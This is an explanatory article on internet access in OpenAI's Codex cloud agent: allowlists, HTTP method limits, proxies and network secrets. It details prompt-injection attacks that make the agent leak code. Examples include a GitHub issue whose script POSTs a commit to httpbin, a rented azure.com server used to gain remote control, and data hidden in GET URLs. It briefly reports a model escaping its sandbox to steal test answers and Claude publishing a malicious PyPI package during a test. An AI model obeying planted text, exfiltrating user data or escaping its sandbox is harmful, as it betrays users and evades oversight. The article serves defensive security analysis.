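# Internet access in Codex cloud: domain allowlists and prompt-injection warnings

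## What OpenAI added in June 2025 and the attack it warned about

Codex cloud is a coding agent from OpenAI. It uses a language model to read and edit a software project's files and run commands, choosing each step based on the last. It runs on OpenAI's servers, unlike Codex CLI, which runs on the user's own computer. On 3 June 2025, OpenAI let users give the agent internet access while it works. This access is off by default, and OpenAI warned that a stranger can plant instructions in a web page or bug report. An agent that reads them may carry them out, and may even send the user's code to the stranger.

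### The launch without internet access

OpenAI released Codex cloud on 16 May 2025. *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes how a task runs. The user connects a repository (a project's files and the record of changes to them) from the hosting site GitHub and types a task, such as fixing a bug or writing a new feature. OpenAI copies the repository into a container, an isolated computing environment created for that task. The agent typically works for 1 to 30 minutes, running the project's tests as it goes. At the end it commits its changes, saving them as an entry in the project's history, and the user sees the altered lines next to a log of the commands that produced them. The user can then ask for revisions or open a pull request, which proposes the change on GitHub so that other people can review it before it enters the project.

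Each task has two phases. In the setup phase, scripts use the internet to fetch the code and install its dependencies, the third-party packages the project relies on. In the agent phase, the model takes over. At launch, OpenAI turned off internet access before the agent phase began, so the model could not open a website, call an outside service or download a package that the setup scripts had missed.

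OpenAI gave its reasons the same day in the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), a safety document about codex-1, the version of its o3 model that ran the agent. Some of them don't involve outside attackers. If the agent has no network access, a malicious user cannot use it to attack other people's servers, and it cannot accidentally flood a website with requests or wipe a remote database.

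The remaining reason was prompt injection, in which an agent follows text it reads as if it were the user's instruction. OpenAI warned that Codex could encounter such text while looking up documentation or investigating an error, and might then leak the user's codebase, add a backdoor to the code or delete data. Without network access, the agent never sees hostile web pages, and if hostile text reaches it by another route, it can't send anything out. OpenAI acknowledged that such text could also come from the repository, its dependencies or anything else the user had put into the environment, the saved configuration in which a task runs.

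For those cases OpenAI relied partly on training. It taught codex-1 to ignore injected instructions, then tested it on a new set of attacks in the Codex setting, which the model ignored 98% of the time. The set included attempts to make the model abandon its task and attempts to make it do something specific later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. Neither kind involves stealing data, so the score is weak evidence about data theft, the most important attack once Codex had internet access.

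### The change of 3 June 2025

The sealed container made ordinary programming awkward, because a task may need a package that nobody installed beforehand, or a project's tests may need to contact an outside service. Less than three weeks after launch, OpenAI allowed internet access during the agent phase. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI enhances agentic AI development with improvements to Codex* (2025), the access was meant for installing dependencies, upgrading packages and running tests that depend on external resources. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team (now Business) plans got the option first, with Enterprise customers to follow. Codex cloud itself also became available that day to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

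Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said when announcing the option that it involved complex tradeoffs and that "people should read about the risks carefully and use when it makes sense". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) passed on this advice the same day in *Codex agent internet access* and found OpenAI's approach sensible on the whole.

In its February 2026 system card for a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained that it had started with the network disabled as a precaution while it gathered feedback. Users replied that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves how much access to grant. It is hard to know how well users in general understand the risks. The attack is simple to describe, but people can easily miss it in a particular case.

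### Why a language model obeys text it was only meant to read

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the database the command in advance with blanks in it. The database then treats whatever fills the blanks as data, even if it looks like a command.

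Language models have no such cure, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. The user's request and the contents of a web page arrive in the same sequence. In one of the article's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so because it has no built-in way to separate text it should assess from instructions it should follow.

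Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text for suspicious phrases. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. The article advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to use other safeguards to limit what it can do when that happens.

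OpenAI's figures fit that view. OpenAI reported the same 0.98 for GPT-5-Codex, a successor to codex-1, in September 2025. In August 2026 it published results for its GPT-5.6 family, but these came from different tests and can't be compared directly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions planted in web pages, files, code repositories and similar material succeeded on average 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the three models. The model with the 3.77% rate failed only about 0.05% of the time when the attack came directly from the user's side of the conversation. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, and the chance of a real breach could be higher or lower.

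Even a 2% failure rate matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, about 35 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) similarly criticizes commercial filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

### The GitHub issue example

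OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the new option, includes a worked example of an attack. In it, the user writes only "Fix this issue" and a link to a GitHub issue. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests, and anyone with a GitHub account can usually write one on a public project.

The agent opens the link and reads the issue. Under the heading "Bug with script", the writer claims that a script causes a 404 error, the web's code for a missing page. The writer then gives the one-line script and asks the reader to run it and provide the output.

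The line contains two commands. The first, `git show HEAD`, prints the latest commit in the repository. The second uses `curl`, a common tool for making web requests, to send that output in the body of a POST request to httpbin, a public testing site that stands in for the attacker's server. The agent runs the line as asked, and the user's latest commit leaves the container. Sending private code, data or secrets to someone who should not have them is called exfiltration.

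The attack exposes more than the last commit message, which is the only loss OpenAI describes. By default, `git show HEAD` prints both the message and the line-by-line changes, so the attacker receives source code and any password the commit contains.

The example works as a warning because the issue looks so normal. It doesn't contain a phrase like "ignore your previous instructions", and human developers often start by running the script from a bug report to reproduce the fault. The instructions are visible on the issue page, although OpenAI calls them hidden, so a user would miss them only by pasting the link without reading the page. Even a user who reads it has to know what the `curl` options mean to recognize the attack.

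Fouad Matin, who works on agent robustness and control at OpenAI, went through the same example at a conference a day or two after the change. In *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (2025), he attributes the agent's compliance to its training. OpenAI trains Codex to follow instructions closely, and the issue contains instructions. Further training, which Matin said OpenAI was working on, can teach the model to be suspicious of such requests, but it is more dependable to prevent the container from reaching httpbin. The domain allowlist, the user's list of sites the agent may contact, is meant to do this.

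The attack would have failed under the May 2025 design because the agent could neither open the issue nor send the request. If the same text had been in a file in the repository, the agent could have read it and run the command, but the request would still have failed.

The Chinese edition of OpenAI's page, *智能体互联网访问*, still had the example in September 2026, but with softer wording. The English text had stated that Codex will fetch and run the script. The Chinese text says a leak may occur if the agent follows the instructions, which fits the test results better.

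### The four risks and OpenAI's advice

OpenAI names four risks: prompt injection, exfiltration, the inclusion of malware or vulnerable code, and the use of content with licence restrictions. The last two don't require an attacker to target the user. An agent may install a malicious package by mistake, for instance one whose name is a single character off from the intended package. Matin stresses that such a package can do its damage later. It may do little harm inside the container, then enter the project with the rest of the change and run on machines that hold far more than one repository. The agent may also copy code from the web whose licence terms the user's project cannot meet. Some open-source licences, for example, require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to publish that program's source.

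OpenAI advises users to allow only the domains and types of web request that the task needs, to point Codex only at trusted resources, and always to review its output and work log. Sticking to trusted resources is harder than it sounds, because most developers would call GitHub a trusted site, yet the attack in the example comes from a GitHub page that a stranger wrote.

Review works well against some of the four risks but poorly against exfiltration. Someone who reads the proposed change before accepting it may notice a strange new dependency or a copied block of code. But they will find the `curl` command in the work log only after the data has been sent. The log can then help them learn what leaked and which passwords to replace.

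### The lethal trifecta

Two weeks after the change, Willison said that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and has collected dozens of cases of it in products from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, but they did not make the models immune to the planted text.

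OpenAI's example has all three parts. The repository is the private data, the issue is the untrusted content, and the POST request is the way to send data out. Before June 2025, Codex cloud already had access to private data and to some untrusted content, in files and dependencies that other people had written. Internet access adds a way to send data out and exposes Codex to much more untrusted content.

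The example is less clear about how private the data is. Published commits in a public repository are not secret, and strangers normally can't file issues on a private one. The danger arises when an agent with access to a company's private code reads an issue on a public project, perhaps a library the company uses. Willison describes a real attack of this kind on GitHub's official connector for AI agents. An attacker could file an issue on a public repository, and an agent that read it could fetch material from the user's private repositories and expose it in a pull request.

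The trifecta only covers data theft. Planted text can also get the agent to write a backdoor into the user's code, which requires no outgoing connection. That text can reach the agent through a dependency even when internet access is off. The user then relies on whoever reviews the change before merging to catch the backdoor.

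## How the access settings work

The internet access setting applies only to the agent phase of a Codex cloud task. The setup phase always has full internet access.

### From setup to the agent phase

A task begins when OpenAI creates the container and copies the repository into it. *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (2026), a guide to the settings as of May 2026, lists the next steps in order. If the environment has no saved container, OpenAI runs the user's setup script and saves the result for later tasks. If a saved container exists, OpenAI instead runs a maintenance script to update it. OpenAI applies the internet access policy and starts the agent only after these steps.

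The setup script may need a password, for instance to download a company's private packages. Users can store such credentials in the environment as secrets. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI removes secrets after setup, before the agent phase starts. A planted instruction therefore can't get the agent to send out the stored password. But the agent can still read the password if the setup script writes it into a configuration file, or if a developer once committed it to the repository.

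Leaving the network open during setup carries little risk of prompt injection because no language model is reading web pages at that point. But installing a package often means running a stranger's code. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, has long let packages run scripts when a user installs them. A malicious package's script could access the secrets and an unrestricted network, and the domain allowlist would not stop it. Anything it left behind could also end up in the saved container and reach later tasks.

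### The switch and the list of domains

Each environment has its own switch for internet access in the agent phase, so a user can keep one project offline and let another reach the web. The switch starts at Off, which blocks everything. Turning it On brings up the domain allowlist, for which OpenAI offers three presets:

- **None** is an empty list, to which the user adds domains one by one.
- **Common dependencies** is a ready-made list of 71 domains that developers often need for downloading and building software. The user can add more.
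- **All (unrestricted)** lets the agent contact any domain.

The name "None" is a little confusing because it refers to the starting allowlist, not the amount of access. Until the user adds a domain, None has the same effect as Off.

Most of the 71 domains belong to services that distribute software. They include package registries such as npmjs.org for JavaScript, pypi.org for Python and crates.io for Rust, and the sites of Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu. Docker.io, quay.io and others supply container images, which are ready-made system setups. The list also includes the home pages of programming languages and build tools, and two sites that publish standard descriptions of data formats. GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge are included because projects often fetch code directly from them.

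A few entries (google.com, microsoft.com, azure.com and oracle.com) cover far more than developer tools, especially if each entry also allows its subdomains, such as packages.microsoft.com. Entries presumably do allow subdomains, because the list contains only npmjs.org and pythonhosted.org, while npm downloads packages from registry.npmjs.org and Python's installer gets most of its files from files.pythonhosted.org. Otherwise, the preset would block the package downloads it is mainly meant to allow.

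OpenAI says it will keep the list up to date as tools change. In September 2026, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's page had the same 71 domains as the English one. They included rubyforge.org, the former address of a Ruby project hosting site that closed in 2014. This dead entry does little harm, but it suggests that nobody has removed domains from the list to reduce risk.

### The limit on HTTP methods

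Codex cloud also lets users allow all web request methods or only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. GET retrieves a page or file, HEAD retrieves only the information about it, and OPTIONS retrieves a list of the methods the server accepts. The other methods mostly send or change data. POST submits data, PUT and PATCH create or alter a record, and DELETE removes one.

The restricted setting is meant to let the agent read from the web without writing to it. Ordinary package downloads still work because they use GET, but some harmless operations fail. For example, when Git downloads a repository over HTTPS, it normally uses a POST request to tell the server which commits it needs. A project that gets a dependency from GitHub this way would therefore fail during the agent phase, even with github.com on the allowlist, unless the setup script had already fetched the dependency.

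### The proxy

The container has no direct route to the internet during the agent phase. Web requests go through a proxy, a program between the container and the internet that can allow, block or alter traffic. The container stores the proxy's address in the variables HTTP_PROXY and, for encrypted traffic, HTTPS_PROXY, which many programs check before they connect. `curl`, for example, sends its requests to the proxy, which checks each request's domain against the allowlist and its method against the permitted ones. If both are allowed, the proxy forwards the request and returns the response.

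Almost all web traffic now uses HTTPS, and a proxy that only forwards an encrypted connection can identify the destination site but not whether the request is a GET or a POST. To enforce the method limit, the proxy has to decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again. Programs in the container must then accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real site's, and a program with its own fixed list of trusted certificates may reject it.

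The restriction holds even if the agent tries to bypass it. If planted text leads the agent to clear the HTTP_PROXY variable and connect directly, the connection fails.

### OpenAI's example under different settings

In OpenAI's example of an attack, a GitHub issue contains instructions to run a script that sends the latest commit to httpbin.org in a POST request. The 71 common dependencies include github.com but not httpbin.org. The table shows the worst case, in which the model runs the script whenever it can read the issue.

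| Domain setting | Methods allowed | Can the agent open the issue? | Does the commit get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access off | None | No | No |
| None, with nothing added | All | No | No |
| None, plus github.com | All | Yes | No, httpbin.org is not listed |
| Common dependencies | All | Yes | No, httpbin.org is not listed |
| Common dependencies | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Yes | No, both rules block it |
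| Common dependencies, plus httpbin.org | All | Yes | **Yes** |
| Common dependencies, plus httpbin.org | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Yes | No, the request is a POST |
| All (unrestricted) | All | Yes | **Yes** |
| All (unrestricted) | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Yes | No, the request is a POST |

The attack succeeds only if the user has allowed both the destination and the HTTP method. Few people would knowingly allow an attacker's server, but someone whose test suite calls httpbin.org would have good reason to allow that domain, and the tests might well need POST too.

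With Common dependencies, the agent can still read the malicious issue and try to obey it. The attack fails only because this attacker chose a destination outside the allowlist. An attacker who knows the settings can choose a listed site or put the stolen data in the URL of a GET request, so the table does not rank the settings by general safety.

### What the restrictions cost users

OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains may take trial and error. A developer often doesn't know every site a project contacts, because the requests come from packages inside other packages, and one download may redirect to a second domain. They find out when a command fails, then add the domain and try again. Choosing All avoids this process, and that convenience makes it tempting.

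Posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe failures that a longer allowlist wouldn't fix. These are individual reports, some from the product's first months, and they don't show how common the problems are. In *Codex: ping: connect: Network is unreachable*, a user with permissive network settings asked the agent to run `ping google.com`, a standard connection test, and got the error in the title. Another user pointed out that `ping` doesn't use HTTP and suggested `curl` instead. A web proxy doesn't carry the kind of message `ping` sends.

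Software that uses HTTP can also fail to connect if it skips the proxy. In the thread *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests could not reach the service Alpaca. A reply explained that `fetch`, a function built into the JavaScript runtime Node, must be configured to use HTTP_PROXY, and added that OpenAI's documentation ought to mention this. The error, ENETUNREACH, means only that the network is unreachable, so a user could easily conclude that the allowlist is wrong and start loosening it.

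A later post in the same thread is harder to explain. The user had chosen Common dependencies, added api.openai.com and allowed all methods. Packages installed normally during setup, but every request to OpenAI's service failed once the agent started running. Explicitly configuring Node to use the proxy didn't help, and `curl` failed too. Since `curl` normally follows the proxy variables by default, a program skipping the proxy can't fully explain the failure. The variables may have been missing, or the platform may have had a fault, as the user suspected.

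Removing secrets also caused problems. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, from the research preview, a user couldn't build or test Go projects that relied on private packages. Another found that secrets worked in the terminal for testing an environment but were missing in tasks. This is the intended behaviour, although one user took it for a bug. The setup script therefore has to download every private package in advance, and the agent can't fetch another if it turns out to need one.

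### The rebuilt Codex Cloud

OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a rebuilt Codex Cloud, whose launch coincided with the DevDay conference on 29 September 2026. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), posted on OpenAI's forum the next day, presents reusable environments as the central change: the repository, dependencies, scripts and settings are already in place when a task starts, and the work continues when the user's laptop is off.

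According to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a third-party guide that cites OpenAI's documentation, Codex inspects the project, works out which tools and versions it needs, and prepares and tests a setup. The user reviews the result and publishes it. Each new task then starts from the published files in its own isolated workspace. An existing task keeps its saved files, including uncommitted changes and any tools the agent installed. A malicious program that got into one task could thus still be there when the user resumes that task, but it wouldn't automatically appear in a new one.

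#### Network presets and workspace limits

The new network settings have different names. CodeReport Global's guide recommends starting with the "Package managers" preset or "Custom domains only", then adding the domains the project needs. "Package managers" sounds narrower than Common dependencies, which also includes code hosts and general company sites, but the guide doesn't list the preset's domains or say which setting is the default for a new environment.

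Companies can limit network access across a whole workspace. CodeReport Global reports that a workspace's "Agent Security" settings can restrict it, so employees may not be able to choose every preset. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* describes two further permissions. The first, to use cloud tasks, is off by default in Enterprise workspaces that have not enabled them. The second, to create or edit environments shared across the workspace, is also off by default, though members with cloud access can create personal environments without it. The second permission matters because everyone who uses a shared environment uses one person's network settings and credentials.

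It is unclear whether older environments kept their allowlists. OpenAI's help page states that existing Enterprise "cloud-access settings" carry over to the rebuilt product, but these settings determine whether people can run cloud tasks at all, not which domains the agent can contact. As late as 3 September 2026, OpenAI's documentation described Off, On and the three original presets. Anyone who set up an environment under that system would have to check it themselves, because the help page does not confirm that the environment's domain list or method limit still applies.

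#### Network secrets

The old design protected credentials by taking them away from the agent, which meant the agent couldn't use them. The rebuilt version has network secrets, which let a program use a credential without seeing it. According to CodeReport Global, the program receives a placeholder and puts it in its request where the credential would go. The proxy then replaces the placeholder with the real credential if the user has allowed that credential to be sent to the request's destination. This works only for HTTPS requests on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

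If the agent follows a planted instruction to send all its passwords to httpbin.org, the attacker gets only a placeholder for each network secret, and the placeholder is useless elsewhere. Ordinary environment variables lack this protection because programs in the environment receive their values directly.

The agent can still misuse a network secret at the approved site. If the credential allows it to delete records there, an agent following an injected instruction to delete them would send a request with a valid credential. The user therefore has to limit what the credential permits as well as where it can be sent, and CodeReport Global advises against putting production (live-system) credentials into a shared environment for convenience. Network secrets also don't protect the source code, which the agent must read to work.

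By December, users could also give Codex temporary credentials through OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity between services, according to Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* (2026), which cites OpenAI's developer account on X. These credentials expire automatically, so a stolen one is useful only for a limited time.

#### Private networks

Many companies keep test servers and databases off the public internet. The rebuilt Codex Cloud can reach them through Tailscale, a service that joins a customer's machines into a private network. The user creates a key in Tailscale. Each new cloud task uses the key to join the network as a temporary device, which Tailscale removes after it goes offline.

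Codex still uses the proxy to reach HTTP and HTTPS addresses on the private network. A program can make other TCP connections, such as to a database, if it requests a tunnel through the proxy. UDP, which many calls and games use, does not work, and neither does `ping`. Other machines can't open connections to the Codex device.

These technical limits don't determine which machines the agent may contact. Tailscale warns that, by default, Codex could reach nearly everything on the customer's network. It advises customers to tag Codex devices and write access rules for that tag, so that the agent can reach a particular test server, for example, but not everything available to the person who created the key. It also advises them to let keys expire, and they can turn on network traffic logs if their plan includes them. OpenAI's domain settings don't replace these rules. If an agent reads a hostile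 web page while connected to internal systems, it could leak or damage much more than one repository.

#### Browser and desktop use

On 2 December 2026, Punto Informatico reported that Codex Cloud could also operate a browser and a desktop inside its cloud environment. To fix a fault in a web application, the agent can open the application, click through it to reproduce the fault, change the code and check whether the fault is gone. Previously, it could run a project's tests but could not use the program as a person would.

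A browser makes a domain list harder to manage. A single page may load scripts, images and fonts from a dozen domains, and logging in or submitting a form usually requires a POST request, so a strict configuration would break many sites a user might want to test. Punto Informatico does not report whether the same domain settings apply to the browser's traffic and the agent's commands. If they don't, an agent that can't send a commit to httpbin.org with `curl` might still be able to paste it into a form there.

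## Simon Willison's assessment and the tests of the allowlist

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", reviewed the new internet access setting on the day it appeared. He liked the design but suspected that OpenAI's ready-made allowlist might include a site an attacker could use. A security researcher found such a site within a week.

### Willison's view of the feature and of sandboxes

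In his post of 3 June 2025, Willison approved of the domain allowlist and of leaving internet access off by default. He worried that any of the 71 domains in Common dependencies "might turn out to host a surprise exfiltration vector", so he also thought it wise to limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. He was giving a first reaction to OpenAI's documentation and had not tested the domains.

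Willison (2025) described his broader view of coding agents in *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk he gave that October to users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He gets the most from agents when he lets them work without asking for approval. An agent that asks every few steps needs constant attention, while an unrestricted one once solved a difficult setup problem for him in 40 minutes with three further prompts. But he also assumes that anyone who can get text into the model's input can control what the agent does next, including which tools it uses. He doesn't consider AI filters that look for malicious instructions a security defence, because they miss some attacks.

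Willison argues that the only credible solution is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can reach. He prefers sandboxes that run on someone else's computer, because an attack then can't damage the user's own machine, and he calls Codex Cloud an excellent example.

Willison's praise for Codex Cloud is mostly about where the agent runs. A sandbox has to control access to files, which he considers easy, and network connections, which he considers really hard. Network control also matters most for preventing data theft. Willison has little to lose because most of his code is already public, but he tells people with sensitive code to think more carefully about network restrictions. His recommendation of Codex Cloud therefore doesn't extend to using Common dependencies with a private repository.

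In *58 posts tagged “sandboxing”*, Willison took the same position in August 2026, when he agreed with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an agent at risk of attack needs a sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic. Rehberger had just attacked Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides which commands may run, and put the attack's success rate at 80%. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's command.

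Sandboxes can fail too. In July 2026, Willison wrote about an unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails for that test, so the incident is weak evidence of how likely Codex is to escape from its container.

### Rehberger's test of azure.com

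Rehberger tested Willison's worry about the 71 domains in June 2025. *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the test and is part of his August 2025 series of daily reports on prompt injection. He searched the list for a domain where an attacker could read a log of incoming requests or, worse, run a server, and azure.com stood out.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rents computers to the public, and customers can give them public names that end in azure.com. Rehberger's test confirmed that the azure.com entry also covers these names, so the proxy treated his server like one of Microsoft's.

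Rehberger then planted an instruction in a GitHub issue and asked Codex to investigate the issue. The instruction looked like a request to reproduce an error. Codex followed it, downloading and running a program that gave him remote control of the container.

This goes well beyond OpenAI's example, in which a planted command sends out one commit and then ends. Rehberger could look around the container, read its settings and variables, and choose what to do next. A real attacker could have copied the source code, used the container's computing power, or altered the code that Codex would return to the user.

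Codex also began its reply to Rehberger with "Heyo, I'm Copirate" because he had accidentally left an instruction file for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, in the repository. The file was harmless, but the reply shows how easily text in a repository can change the agent's behaviour.

The possible damage was limited because the container held only what the user had put into that environment, without the secrets that OpenAI removes after setup. Rehberger doesn't report how many attempts the attack took, so the test gives no success rate. But it does show that the allowlist didn't stop the connection once the model had followed the instructions in the issue.

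The allowlist failed because it checks a site's name but can't check who runs the computer behind it. Checking the name is enough for a domain like debian.org, where one project controls the addresses. Microsoft owns azure.com, but its customers control many of the computers with names under it. OpenAI presumably included the domain because Microsoft hosts code and packages at addresses under dev.azure.com. If OpenAI had listed only those addresses, the proxy would have blocked Rehberger's server.

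### OpenAI's response

Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. Embrace The Red gives no explanation from the company.

It was arguably reasonable to close the report, because Rehberger had demonstrated a risk that OpenAI had already disclosed. The attack works only if the user has turned on internet access and chosen a setting that allows azure.com, and the settings screen repeats OpenAI's warning at that point. The proxy also worked as designed, since azure.com was on the allowlist.

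But OpenAI wrote the list, and someone who picks a preset called "Common dependencies" has little reason to suspect that it allows access to computers that anyone can rent. The warning doesn't mention this. The preset is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice to allow only necessary domains, because hardly any project needs the Haskell, Perl, Swift and Rust sites together.

OpenAI promises to update the list partly "based on feedback", but Rehberger wrote in August 2025 that OpenAI had not acted on feedback about restricting it. In September 2026, azure.com was still on the list. By then, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's documentation suggested starting with a preset that is known to work and narrowing it as needed.

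Rehberger recommends starting instead with a list of only the exact domains the user wants Codex to reach. He called OpenAI's custom allowlist "a great addition" that other vendors should offer too. A custom list takes more trial and error, but it leaves out shared domains that the project never uses.

Rehberger tested the original product. It is unclear whether the "Package managers" preset in the rebuilt Codex Cloud of September 2026 includes azure.com.

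### Other risky domains

PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the risks it describes, says that removing azure.com would not make the preset safe. Its *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (May 2026) rates Common dependencies as a high risk and unrestricted access as critical. One reason is that attackers know many people use the same preset, so they can design an attack around its domains. PromptArmor also states that Rehberger's attack "remains viable today", but it doesn't describe a new test.

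PromptArmor advises companies to keep internet access off. For projects that need access, PromptArmor recommends starting with the empty list, adding domains after checking each one, and creating a new environment for each use. It still rates this option medium risk, because users may add a reputable site without realizing how an attacker could use it.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), published ten days later, explains the risk of allowing sites where anyone can publish. An agent could put private data in an npm package or a public GitHub repository, where the attacker could collect it. GitHub pages can also give the agent further malicious instructions after the first ones have worked.

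An accident at Anthropic shows that an agent can publish a package without help. In July 2026, Willison summarized the company's review of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was real. Claude got an address from a free email provider, used it to open an account on PyPI, the Python package registry, and uploaded a malicious package. Automated scanners removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Claude was trying to complete an attack exercise, and no outsider had planted an instruction. But pypi.org is on OpenAI's list, and a real attacker could give an agent an account so that it wouldn't have to create one.

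Rehberger exploited shared hosting. PromptArmor gives amazonaws.com, the domain of Amazon's cloud service, as another example, although Common dependencies doesn't include it. If a project needs one server on a shared domain, the user should list that server's full name, because listing the parent domain would let the agent reach every other customer's servers too.

The danger is harder to spot when a service accepts an attacker's credentials. The attacker can include their own access key in the planted text, with instructions for the agent to use it. The agent then uploads the user's files to the attacker's account on a well-known company's service.

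PromptArmor demonstrated this with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact Anthropic's own API, the interface programs use to access its services. The attack sent the user's files through the API to another Anthropic account. An allowlist containing only the API's domain would not have prevented the theft, because the user would also have needed to check which account the agent was using.

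### Why GET-only access still leaks data

Limiting HTTP methods, as Willison supports, makes sense against several of these attacks because publishing or uploading usually requires more than a GET request. But four examples from Common dependencies show that the limit doesn't block every attack.

| Way to send data out | Domain on the list | Does GET-only access block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a package on npm | npmjs.org | Yes, publishing uses PUT |
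| Push code to a public GitHub repository | github.com | Yes, pushing uses POST |
| Contact a server rented from Azure | azure.com | No, the web address can carry data |
| Fill in an attacker's Google form through a link | google.com | No, according to PromptArmor |

A GET request sends the server the URL of the requested page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this in ChatGPT. The attacker plants text instructing the model to open a URL with private data, such as the user's email address, added to the end. Websites commonly log the URLs people request, so the attacker only has to read the log. HEAD and OPTIONS requests also include URLs, so they can leak data in the same way.

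The limit does make it more awkward to steal a lot of data. Many web servers accept addresses of up to about 8,000 characters by default, so a password fits easily into one request. A megabyte of source code grows by about a third when encoded for use in an address, and would take roughly 170 requests, but a short script can send those quickly.

Rehberger doesn't state which HTTP methods the test environment allowed, so it is unclear whether a GET-only limit would have stopped that program. The limit wouldn't have prevented the download, which needs only GET. A program designed to work within the limit could also fetch its next command with one GET request and send the result in the URL of another.

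Another reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites, according to OpenAI, is that many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check of only the first domain can miss the real destination. This should matter less in Codex cloud, because a program that follows a redirect there normally makes a second request through the same proxy, which checks the new domain against the allowlist.

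For ChatGPT, OpenAI checks whether its web crawler has already seen the exact address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls this method a significant improvement, although small amounts of data can still leak.

### The Silent Egress experiment

Rehberger's test shows that an allowlist can fail, but not how well one works when the attacker's server is outside it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) measured this. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a simple agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small model they ran on their own equipment. They gave the agent a fake secret and always asked it to summarize a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server as part of a web address.

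The main experiment had 480 runs, 30 for each of 16 combinations of conditions. The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page, used direct links and redirects, and had the agent send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs, its final answer to the user looked harmless. It never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text was the cause.

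The attack worked in 77% of runs when the agent sent the secret in pieces, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. But splitting it meant that each request carried only a few characters, which a filter looking for complete passwords could miss.

Lan and colleagues then ran 270 more tests to compare defences, with 30 runs for each condition. They used the simplest version of the attack, which always succeeded when there was no defence.

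| Defence | Runs in which the agent contacted the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Hardened system prompt | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Tags and hardened system prompt | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| Domain allowlist | 0 of 30 (0%) |

A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to the model. The hardened version included a rule never to follow instructions from web content. With only 30 runs, its true leak rate could plausibly be between about half and four-fifths, but the gap between that rate and the allowlist's is too large to be chance.

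With the allowlist in place, the agent still tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, but the network check blocked every attempt. The same protection should carry over to Codex cloud, where the proxy also enforces the list regardless of what the model does.

The high success rate of the attacks is much less informative about Codex, because the researchers deliberately made the attacker's task easy by putting the secret in the text the model was reading and giving the model few other instructions. They suggest that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. OpenAI's own tests of codex-1 suggest the opposite, although the two sets of attacks are too different to compare directly.

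The experiment also doesn't show that Common dependencies is safe. Its allowlist had four domains, three of them belonging to a fictional company, and didn't accept subdomains. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was "unambiguously outside a reasonable allowlist". They acknowledge that a real attacker could use a legitimate site instead, for instance by breaking into one or taking over an abandoned subdomain.

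Rehberger didn't need to do that, because Azure rents out suitable addresses. The four-domain list is much closer to the short custom list he recommends than to OpenAI's 71 domains. If the researchers had allowed azure.com and its subdomains and hosted the attacker's server there, the allowlist would have let all 30 attempts through.

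## How other agents with web access are limited

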